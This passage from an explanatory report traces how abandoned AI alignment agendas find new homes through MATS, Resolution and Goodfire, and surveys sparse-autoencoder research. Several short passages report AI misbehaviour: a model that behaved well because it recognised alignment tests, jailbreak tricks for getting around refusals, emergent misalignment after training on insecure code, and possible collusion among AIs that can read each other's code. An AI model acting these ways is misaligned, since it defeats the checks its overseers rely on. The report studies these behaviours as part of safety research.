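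The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks and gives scholars at least an hour a week with a mentor. Scholars who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS says about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one. The extension matters for adoption because ten weeks is rarely enough for more than a first result. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of the 36 scholars in the 2024 extension published a paper, a forum post or code.

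Streams differ in who chooses the project. In one stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the scholars. The "megastream" pools mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations. In the first week, dozens of researchers pitch projects to its scholars, who may also pitch their own ideas. The scholars try some projects and state their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main decision-maker. The mentor of a stream on AI welfare wants applicants to arrive with their own ideas, but still selects the scholar and discusses the options with them before work starts.

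Mentors also have to compete for a place. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to accept 80, according to *MATS mentor selection*. MATS wanted to choose mentors by asking experts with different views of the field to assess the research directions. An agenda that a well-known organization has just dropped could be at a disadvantage in such a poll.

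An agenda therefore reaches scholars only if somebody offers to mentor it and MATS accepts the offer. This suggests the hypothesis that a fellowship can expand work on an agenda that already has a mentor but cannot revive one without a mentor. If this is right, an orphaned agenda with a MATS stream should have an active advocate, and a stream's projects should change when its mentor's views do. Scholars who revived a dropped agenda on their own would be evidence against the hypothesis.

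### Who got in

The most detailed selection figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses that names no author or publisher. It is almost certainly MATS's own internal work. It draws on application records, mentors' evaluations and alumni surveys from several cohorts, which hardly anyone outside MATS would have, and in *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* the writer calls the earlier selection process "what we had before". Without an official endorsement, it still deserves some caution. Its tables look more reliable than its commentary. At one point the writer calls policy the second-largest track, although the table shows more applicants for theory.

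*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 received offers. The offer rates below are calculated from its counts.

| Track selected | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked by a stream | Offered | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
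| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants could select several tracks, so the offers by track count some people more than once and add up to 186. The empirical and theory offers alone add up to 143, so at least 17 people with offers had selected both. Some of them may have joined empirical streams, so the number who went on to do theory could be well below 36.

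Streams ranked about a third of the theory applicants who reached the mentors, compared with 23% of empirical applicants. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got offers, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical ones. Theory mentors may have wanted more people than they had places for. The overlap between tracks makes this uncertain, but a shortage of willing newcomers does not seem to have been the main limit on theory.

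The scoring also favored people whose experience matched the existing streams. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, and graders cut that half by 40% if the applicant's experience was distant from the streams they had applied to. This is a sensible way to find scholars who can start quickly, but it does little for someone who has spent years on a subject that no current mentor studies.

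### Where alumni go

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier announcement, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, gives 80% for people who graduated before 2025. Both figures are the program's claims about its own success, but they refer to all alumni in each period.

A survey from the third quarter of 2025 produced higher figures from a much less representative group. It had 123 respondents, and the analysts could assign 106 of them to a cohort. In the MATS survey table, 83% to 100% of each cohort reported working at an AI safety organization, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at frontier labs, which is hard to believe and may be a coding error. Alumni chose whether to answer, and those with good jobs in the field had more reason to. The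 analysts treat the results as an upper bound.

Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of adoption, because a scholar can stay in AI safety and never return to the mentor's agenda. Asked in the survey how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Most of these would be just as useful in a job on a different agenda.

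### Theory streams and the people behind them

The MATS theory track for autumn 2026 included four agendas already mentioned in connection with academics, independents and departing teams. The arrangements in the table come from MATS's description of the track.

| Agenda | Who supports it | How scholars find a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, especially trust | Abram Demski | Demski explains the current state of the research and they settle on a topic by about week two |
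| Mechanistic explanations of neural networks | The Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Scholar and mentor decide together, within ARC's research goals |
| Singular learning theory (SLT) | Two mentors who apply it to AI safety | The mentors suggest several options |
| Parameter decomposition | Lee Sharkey | They reach a consensus, and projects should at least draw on Sharkey's methods |

Each agenda still had an advocate. Scholars who worked with Demski or Sharkey joined efforts already under way to continue an agenda, and ARC still supported its own. ARC pairs scholars with its staff in its Berkeley office, where the scholars spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. Another stream, in London, covered mechanistic estimation and heuristic arguments, which ARC also studies.

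This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because MATS only lists streams that have mentors. But the rules don't explain why the mentors were people with a long-standing stake in the agenda, since an established researcher could also read an orphaned agenda, become interested and offer a stream on it.

The streams' requirements may explain why that is uncommon. Demski tells applicants that their fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophical skill might prove theorems without being able to tell which are useful. Demski has worked on tiling for years and can supply some of that judgment, but a mentor new to the subject would have to acquire it first. Theory also takes longer than experiments, and MATS expects many scholars to keep refining their results after the program ends.

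Streams follow their mentors' thinking quite closely. For summer 2026, Sharkey asked that projects be informed by stochastic parameter decomposition, the method from Sharkey's 2025 paper with Bushnaq and Braun. Another description of the stream broadens this to parameter decomposition in general and two other ways of thinking about interpretability. Sharkey sets the area but lets scholars choose their own directions within it, because motivation matters for good research.

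### What sparse autoencoders were meant to do

A language model represents each piece of text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the entries one at a time explains little. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept is a direction in the space of possible lists, and only a few are active at once. If x is the list, then

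x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are the directions for the m concepts and most of the a's are zero.

An SAE tries to recover those directions. One part of it, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list z, and another part, the decoder, uses z to build an approximation of x, written x̂. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activity in z, which pushes most entries toward zero, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a z with 73,728 entries, 32 times as many as in x.

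Each entry in z is called a latent. To learn what a latent represents, researchers typically show a language model some passages that activate it and some that don't, then ask for a label such as "mentions of dogs". The safety argument for this work was that a complete, readable list of a model's concepts would let people check the model for deception. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* still gives this as the aim, and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on it full time.

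### DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

In work from March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help with a useful task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, in this case detecting prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. Smith and colleagues trained detectors on some types of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and tested them on others. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

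The simple detector was a linear probe, which was trained on labeled examples and used a weighted sum of all the activations. The other detector could use only a few SAE latents. The team expected the SAE detector to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because relying on a few meaningful concepts would give it less opportunity to learn accidental quirks of the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

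It isn't clear why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as designed while the probe combines many concepts. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find and remove quirks in the data that might have misled the linear probe. Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have made them change direction. They worried more about the pattern across several projects, because a real advance should not have struggled so much to beat simple methods.

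One of those projects involved a MATS scholar, Joshua Engels, whom Neel Nanda had supervised. Engels was a lead author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which found that simple baselines could match several apparent advantages of SAEs. An earlier version of the work had been more favorable, and the researchers called their newer results "substantially more negative" in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

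### Did the scholars follow Nanda?

Nanda leads the DeepMind team and had worked with about 60 MATS scholars by 2026, so his stream is a natural place to look for a mentor's influence. In the rounds before 2025, he was mostly interested in SAE projects. This had a large effect on the literature. Nanda co-authored about a dozen of the outputs that the *Shallow review* lists under sparse coding for the year to November 2025, more than a quarter of the total. They include Matryoshka SAEs, a design that his scholar Bart Bussmann co-invented to fix a known flaw in how SAEs divide up concepts.

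Neel Nanda's MATS stream later changed focus. He dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024 and describes moving from basic science toward monitoring and other practical safety problems. By early 2025 he was telling applicants that he would still supervise SAE projects but expected to diversify. His summer 2026 stream invited scholars to use whatever methods worked, including reading a model's chain of thought.

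*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains the team's reasoning. For much of 2024 they had tried to improve SAEs by reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what lower error would make possible. They learned far more once they had practical tasks to test on. The team also cites an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in alignment tests because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple technique.

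The stream clearly changed direction with its mentor, but Nanda didn't necessarily persuade his scholars to change their views. Engels and others helped produce the evidence that changed his. Turnover also makes persuasion unnecessary, because a new group arrives every few months and a mentor who loses interest in a method can select people for different projects. Earlier scholars are free to continue with the method, but published lists of papers don't show how many did.

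Work on SAEs with Nanda continued in a narrower form. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) told an audience in December 2025 that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to problems where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Its co-authors included Nanda and Lewis Smith, the first author of the negative results in March.

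The group used SAEs to study text instead of the model that reads it. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of 65,536 latents became active in each, and looked for latents that were more common in one collection than in another. They compared replies from ten leading models to the same prompts and found that Grok-4 was more likely than the others to point out ambiguities in a question. Asking a language model to find such differences directly cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences. The SAE method still depends on language models to label latents and check the findings.

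This is the clearest favorable result since DeepMind's decision, and it fits Nanda's advice almost exactly. It also changes the purpose of the work, because a tool that summarizes how models behave may help with safety but does not give people the complete account of a model's concepts that SAE researchers originally wanted.

### Who continued without DeepMind

Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate its models, and its fellowship has helped develop them. An ordinary SAE produces a set of active latents for every token, or piece of a word, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of them, many about grammar or particular words. To address this, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn in the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, in preliminary work included in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

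In one example, a model asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 answers 95. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the new SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know. Another model rated the new SAE's descriptions as more complete 77% of the time. The new latents were less useful for picking a turn out of a group of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary ones. The fellows' employer still wanted better SAEs, so their work supports the hypothesis as the opposite case to Nanda's stream.

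University groups continued this work on a larger scale. In October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues) reviewed 138 studies that used SAEs on language. Some address the original question of whether the latents correspond to anything a model really computes. Many others take the method and use it for other purposes. Two such uses do not depend on SAEs revealing a deceptive model. One group removes information about a text's language so that a search engine can match documents across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match mathematical statements written for different proof-checking programs, and beats the other methods it tests by giving more weight to rare latents.

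The survey also contains results like DeepMind's. In a test of making a model reply in a chosen language, a simple direction computed from the activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

Korznikov and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at HSE University in Moscow, reported the most awkward result for SAE researchers. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. All four mainly found the common features, which is discouraging for anyone trying to detect a rare one, such as an intention to deceive.

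Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the second experiment compared normal SAEs with versions in which some parts were random and could not learn freely. The partly random versions did almost as well on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and were slightly better at editing specific facts, at 0.73 against 0.72.

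The experiment shows that high scores on these tests are poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. It doesn't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, because in one of the versions each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. The finding is less of a problem for Jiang and colleagues, who could check each claimed difference against the texts.

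### The Moonshot Alignment Program

MATS starts with mentors and lets them define the problems. The Moonshot Alignment Program instead tried to start with the hard part of alignment and recruit people to work on it for up to five weeks. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organizer's account, reports that 298 people applied and about 15 took part. About half of the applicants had doctorates, and some were senior staff at companies such as Nvidia and Meta.

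That is 5% of applicants, close to MATS's offer rate, but MATS turned people away, while the Moonshot program lost them by starting two weeks late and in some disorder. The organizer blames mistakes that were mostly fixable. One was promising personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which required technical knowledge, good communication and several free hours a day. Only the organizer had all three. A volunteer had also built software to rank the applications, but it took days to fix and was slower than reading them by hand.

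The other delay came from writing the research guides for the program's tracks. The organizer had expected a high-level guide to be manageable, but even the more technical team members had to read a lot and learn new mathematics before they could write one. Next time the organizer plans to start from a reading list, ask experienced alignment researchers for help earlier, and allow at least three months for preparation.

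The organizer does not list a lack of mentors as a cause, and better management might have kept many more of the 298. Still, the guides were meant to give newcomers what a MATS mentor provides on the first day, a view of which problems are worth trying and what to learn first. The program shows that hard problems can attract qualified people without a famous mentor, but it ended too early to show whether those people could have made progress.

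### Reviving an agenda without its originator

The hypothesis would be much weaker if scholars had taken up a dropped agenda that nobody was advocating. Some cases come fairly close. MATS scholars helped with the 2024 debate experiments on long stories, in which Irving was not involved, but their supervisors wanted to study debate. Daniel Chiang's mentoring on condensation did not revive a dropped agenda, since Eisenstat was still working on the theory, but it shows that a mentor need not have started the agenda.

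Jesse Hoogland is a different sort of exception. He was a MATS fellow under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and went on to lead Timaeus, which made SLT into an alignment agenda. So a scholar can leave a mentor's agenda and build another. But SLT had not been orphaned, and Hoogland built the agenda after the fellowship, by running an organization.

These cases suggest a small correction to the hypothesis, which is that a fellowship requires a mentor who wants the work done, whether or not that person invented it. MATS scholars have some room to find such a mentor themselves, since they can pitch projects in the megastream and bring proposals to several other streams. A scholar could interest a mentor in an abandoned question this way, then use the extension to produce a second result. According to MATS, alumni have also founded more than 30 initiatives, any of which could later offer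 a stream on an agenda that had no mentor when the initiative's founder was a scholar.

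## New organizations that hire displaced researchers

A new organization can hire several displaced researchers at once, let them keep studying the same question, and pay them for years. No other adopter offers all of this. Universities tend to appoint one person at a time, labs want work that suits their current models, individual grants don't come with colleagues, and fellowships end within a year or so. A new organization has no existing program, so recruits can bring their own. But it needs a funder who will pay for a whole group before the group has produced anything under the new name. The former MIRI researchers never found such a funder through AFFINE. Resolution, which launched in June 2026, had $160 million by July and later hired three of those researchers.

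### Leaving the AI Security Institute

Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at UK AISI, explains in *Reflections on AISI* that the family was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, which led to a new alignment nonprofit, Resolution. Irving had joined AISI believing that most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies, and now calls that "a bad take". Some work, such as experiments with full-scale reinforcement learning, does need a lab. But Irving argues that people inside a lab easily come to see the work that only they can do as the work that matters.

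Resolution's founders launched it as Sequent. They renamed it two weeks later because, Irving explains, a friend's formal verification startup had taken the name about a month before they did. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from AISI. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and more researchers from both places followed. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

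AISI lost an administrator as well as scientists. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, the new co-founder had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, the institute's grant fund. AISI still works on alignment. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* lists a stream for fellows with a group that has an acting lead, and Irving remains an adviser. But a red team looks for failures in existing models, so it is a poor substitute for people working out how to supervise future ones. It is unclear how many members of the original alignment team stayed.

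AISI may find it hard to replace the researchers who left. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI recruits strong junior people much more easily than senior researchers. In the same interview, he advised safety researchers at labs to consider moving to governments, partly because a lab would probably pick up some of the work they left behind. A government institute with few senior researchers is less able to continue the work of people who leave.

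### What Timaeus brought

Timaeus started in 2023 to look for alignment breakthroughs using ideas from mathematics and the sciences, and chose singular learning theory (SLT) as its first subject. Sumio Watanabe developed SLT for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. Ordinary statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, but this count is misleading for a neural network because many parameters can change together without affecting the output. SLT instead uses the learning coefficient λ, which is lower when a solution leaves more room for such changes.

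Suppose a network could settle on one of several solutions after seeing n training examples. To a good approximation, each solution has a score

F = nL + λ log n

where L is its average error on the data. An ideal Bayesian learner, one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, favors the solution with the lowest score. Take a simple solution with L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one with L = 0.10 and λ = 30. (The numbers are invented.) At 1,000 examples, the scores are about 179 and 307, so the learner prefers the simple solution. At 100,000 examples they are about 11,115 and 10,345, and it prefers the accurate one. The switch comes at just under 20,000 examples.

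A switch like this matters for safety because a model's behavior might change suddenly during training. The formula also bears on the problem behind ELK. If an honest reporter and a human simulator make equally few errors in training, the learner will favor whichever has the lower λ, which may not be the honest reporter. Researchers who could estimate λ for real networks might at least learn which one training favors.

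Real training is not Bayesian, though, so researchers had to test whether SLT still applied. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that a series of papers had confirmed key predictions of SLT. It had also applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters, which removed its main doubts about whether the techniques were practical.

Work on SLT has clearly continued at Resolution, since the people who led it at Timaeus are now among the founders. The launch post does not say whether Timaeus will close. Nobody involved had lost faith in the theory, so SLT is orphaned only in the sense that its leaders have left Timaeus.

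### One organization, six areas

Irving gave 80,000 Hours a list of six initial research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Personas are groups of traits that tend to appear together in a model. Researchers found, for example, that a model trained to write insecure code without saying so may also start to praise dictators. Irving hopes that understanding such links better would show researchers how to preserve good traits as a model becomes more capable.

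The founders don't expect any particular one of these areas to succeed, but they would be satisfied if a few, or even one, did. They want principled reasons to expect that a superintelligence will behave well before anyone trains it. Those reasons could come from a better science of how networks learn, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms.

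A few research directors run the areas and report to Irving. They have substantial control over their teams' research, culture and hiring. This matters for an adopted agenda because a director who chooses both the question and the recruits can keep the question from changing. Irving has told researchers whose subject is not on the list to propose it anyway.

The founders argue against dividing the same subjects among six small nonprofits, because groups that trade ideas every six months would manage very few exchanges if superintelligence is only a few years away. In their example, debate might have a safe equilibrium, where neither AI gains by changing its strategy, but practical training might never reach it. Learning theory might show which equilibria training does reach. SLT and scalable oversight could also help each other. SLT may show when in training a model is easiest to influence,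 but not what the model should learn at that point, which oversight methods are meant to determine.

The other argument for size is access to models. Labs may keep their strongest systems private for long periods, and Resolution expects labs to share them only with outsiders who have good security. A large organization can spread the cost of that security over all its teams, along with the cost of tools for automating research, on which the whole plan relies heavily.

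The founders stayed outside the labs partly because they "might need to yell" about bad news. Irving has since told 80,000 Hours that this phrase made speaking out sound like a last resort, when they intend to publish obstacles all the time. Complexity theorists already celebrate results that explain why a famous problem resists proof, and Irving would like alignment theorists to do the same.

### Six weeks and $160 million

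Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and Resolution's computing needs. Resolution reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Demski and a private donor had taken about six months to arrange $100,000.

The base alone is 750 times what Demski requested for a year's work. It won't fund 750 times as much work, because Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and will buy a lot of computing, though not for large training runs. The announcement gives no end date. If 60 people cost $500,000 a year each, including computing, which is only a guess, the base would last a little over three and a half years. The Alignment Project's grants to the ELLIS and Amii researchers last one or two years.

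The conditional part gives Resolution a reason to grow quickly. That helps displaced researchers who need a job now, but it could push directors to fill places before they find people who fit their agendas.

### The MIRI team finds an employer

Resolution's agent foundations team has five members: Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant were on the team that MIRI let go in 2024, and then worked independently for about two years. Gillen describes the new group as continuing research in the spirit of the old one. Two of the three current projects he names build on members' earlier work. One is about understanding concepts and uses Eisenstat's theory of condensation. The other is about trust and legitimacy and follows from Demski's work on when an agent can rely on a successor.

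The third project is to find better foundations for game theory. Gillen gives no details, but an older result shows the kind of problem that standard game theory leaves out. Levine (2026) explains it with the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. The standard advice for strangers who meet once is to defect, but that can change if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

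FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each program can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so both cooperate and φ is true. A formal system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence, so φ is provable and both programs cooperate. The same theorem stops an agent from trusting its successor's proofs in general, but it helps here because FairBot needs "if provable, then true" for only one sentence.

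FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements about the programs. But it may search for a proof forever, and Levine lists how long two practical versions would need to search as an open problem. Levine also warns that AIs able to read one another this well could collude against the people they work for without being noticed.

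The team's work on concepts and trust continues Eisenstat and Demski's own earlier research. They now have salaries and nearby colleagues, which were hard to get when they worked independently. The team also plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

The researchers joined with open reservations. Gillen thinks delaying or stopping the race toward superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research, which is close to the view that led MIRI to part with its theorists. But Gillen concludes that it is still worth adding to what people will eventually need to know. Gillen is also unsure how much AI will speed up this kind of mathematics, and worried before joining that Resolution's automation work might improve AI capabilities in general. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will use existing systems well and avoid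 research that might improve them in general. The team does not want its arrival to be taken as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does. Resolution plans to publish some future discussions of this.

The two sides disagree less about slowing down than it may seem. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow "Now." They are more likely to clash over what each wants from agent foundations. Irving's favorite approach combines personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight, and uses agent foundations to help researchers think about these pieces. The launch post similarly says that some of the deep ideas in agent foundations could be applied to existing language models and combined with oversight methods.

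That would be extraction, even if the people who developed the ideas did it themselves. Gillen seems aware of the danger. The announcement gives curiosity as a second motive for the work, besides preventing extinction, because researchers without it easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. A good test of the federated structure will be whether the team's director can protect that sort of work when another area urgently wants help.

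### Parameter decomposition at a company

A displaced agenda can also move to a business, as when Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun took parameter decomposition from the nonprofit Apollo Research to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes, into simple parts that should each do one job and together add up to the original network. It is meant to show how the network uses concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder can only suggest which concepts are active.

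The first version, developed at Apollo, was attribution-based. It gave each part a full-size set of weights and used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output. It then kept the parts with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the output on their own. This was computationally demanding, since a hundred parts required a hundred sets of weights. The estimates were also unreliable, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and researchers wanted to know the effect of removing a part entirely.

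The stochastic version of June 2025 uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which every piece looks for one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. For each input, the method learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece. It then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, and requires the network to give nearly the same answer as before.

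Suppose a network can both add numbers and translate colors into French. When it translates "red", the pieces used for addition should have an importance of 0. Training might multiply one of them by 0.2 on the first run and 0.7 on the next, and the answer should still be "rouge". If the answer changes, the piece contributes to translation and its importance has to rise. A penalty on high importance keeps the method from rating every piece as essential. One drawback of using small pieces is that a mechanism spread over several layers is split into fragments, which researchers then have to group together.

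In the 2025 papers, researchers tested both versions on toy networks whose correct parts they largely knew. Sharkey's May 2026 post is about the parameters of language models, where results are much harder to check because nobody has a list of the mechanisms a language model contains. The research was always meant to reach language models, so Goodfire's support looks like a real continuation of it. Apollo's reasons for giving up interpretability remain unclear.

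| Agenda | Previous host | New employer | Who moved | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | UK AISI | Resolution | Irving, Pfau and others | Theory and experiments on debate and related methods |
| Singular learning theory | Timaeus | Resolution | Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and others | The theory of how networks learn, now alongside oversight |
| Agent foundations | MIRI, then small grants | Resolution | Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant | Work on trust and concepts |
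| Parameter decomposition | Apollo Research | Goodfire | Sharkey, Bushnaq, Braun | A new version of the method, then language models |

A company's interest in an agenda depends partly on whether the agenda helps the business. Customers may well pay for a tool that explains why a model makes a certain kind of error, but they have less reason to pay for a complete account of the model's mechanisms. Goodfire could therefore keep developing the tool and stop pursuing the complete account. Resolution has to satisfy one very large donor rather than customers.

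### Several agendas with one employer

Resolution says that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first. Coefficient Giving already supplies most of the philanthropic money in the field, so if its staff lost confidence in Resolution, the directors would have trouble finding a replacement on that scale. Resolution intends to raise money from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works. It expects that more could come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic lists its shares.

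This would widen the range of donors without making them independent of the AI industry. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next wave of Coefficient Giving's own money also depends on AI companies' stock market listings. An organization that stayed outside the labs to criticize them might still have a budget that rose and fell with their share prices.

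Hiring is a more immediate concern. According to the launch post, the field already lacks experienced people who could found new organizations, and Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. Resolution also has plenty of competition for such people. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* describes another new nonprofit, led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, that seeks precise definitions of safety and systems with provable guarantees. Coefficient Giving, which pays Resolution to hire senior researchers, is also looking for people like them through *Project Tailwind* to found organizations that take on critical problems "that no one owns".

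The loss to the rest of the field varies by recruit. Demski had been working on tiling alone, so hiring him took nobody from an existing team. The researchers recruited from AISI left behind a grant program whose recipients had been promised expert support.

Resolution also says it does not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentorship. Its founders concede that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, and that healthy sciences get many of their new ideas from contact between generations. They have asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-like positions, and are talking to training organizations. The agent foundations team is a partial exception because it plans to hire junior researchers later. Until then, a newcomer's best way into these agendas may still be a fellowship, if senior people at Resolution have time to mentor.

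This leaves several agendas at risk if one organization changes its strategy. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving whether Resolution might put everything into a single bet if superintelligence seemed close, he gave three reasons why it would not. First, spending more on one area brings diminishing returns, so some of the money would always do more good elsewhere. Second, people will probably still be arguing about how much time is left a week before someone trains a superintelligence, so the moment for such a decision may never be obvious. Third, Resolution does not want its staff to fear suddenly losing their jobs and having to find somewhere else to continue research they still believe in.

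The first reason is persuasive but limited. Irving adds that areas need not be equal in size and that a few people can be enough, so a theory team could survive a large cut. The promise to staff offers less protection than it seems to, since an organization can keep its researchers and still change what they work on. None of the three reasons would help if the main grant ended. MIRI's exit in 2024 left one team looking for money, but if Resolution closed, researchers in oversight, learning theory and agent foundations would all need funding at once, and many would apply to the same few funders.

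Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. This policy would make it easier for others to take up its work if it were later abandoned. Tiling had been hard for outsiders to take up partly because so many of its results were unpublished.

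## Agendas that found no adopter

Tiling had some published results, but an agenda that published nothing could disappear without anyone noticing, because lists of alignment research record public output. These lists also file each idea under whatever name people use that year, so a renamed idea can look abandoned.

### The annual census

The nearest thing to a census is the annual *Shallow review*, which began in 2023 with about 200 links and grew to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the compilers searched more thoroughly. According to *Methodology*, they collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two forums. Language models helped filter more than 3,000 links, but this filter missed things systematically, so people then reviewed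 the results by hand. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry.

This search could easily miss a paper about stopping warehouse robots from breaking things if its authors called the subject "negative side effects" and were not among the 120. The compilers warn that an omission is little evidence about a piece of work, and that less legible work is the most likely to be missing.

Readers have found both invented references and an omission in these reviews. The commenter who reported invented titles under AE Studio's heading in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* also found a critique that did not exist, with a link to a placeholder address. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) left out a researcher's work that the 2023 edition had listed under "social-instinct AGI". The researcher pointed this out and the compilers restored the heading, which kept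 an active agenda from looking as if it had ended.

Each edition has a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. The 2025 graveyard is short and includes half of FAIR (Meta's AI research lab) and the science of evaluations, with a pointer to related work that continues. The compilers checked with the people involved in most of the agendas they moved out of the main list. This makes the graveyard more reliable than a search alone, but it can only include agendas that somebody remembered.

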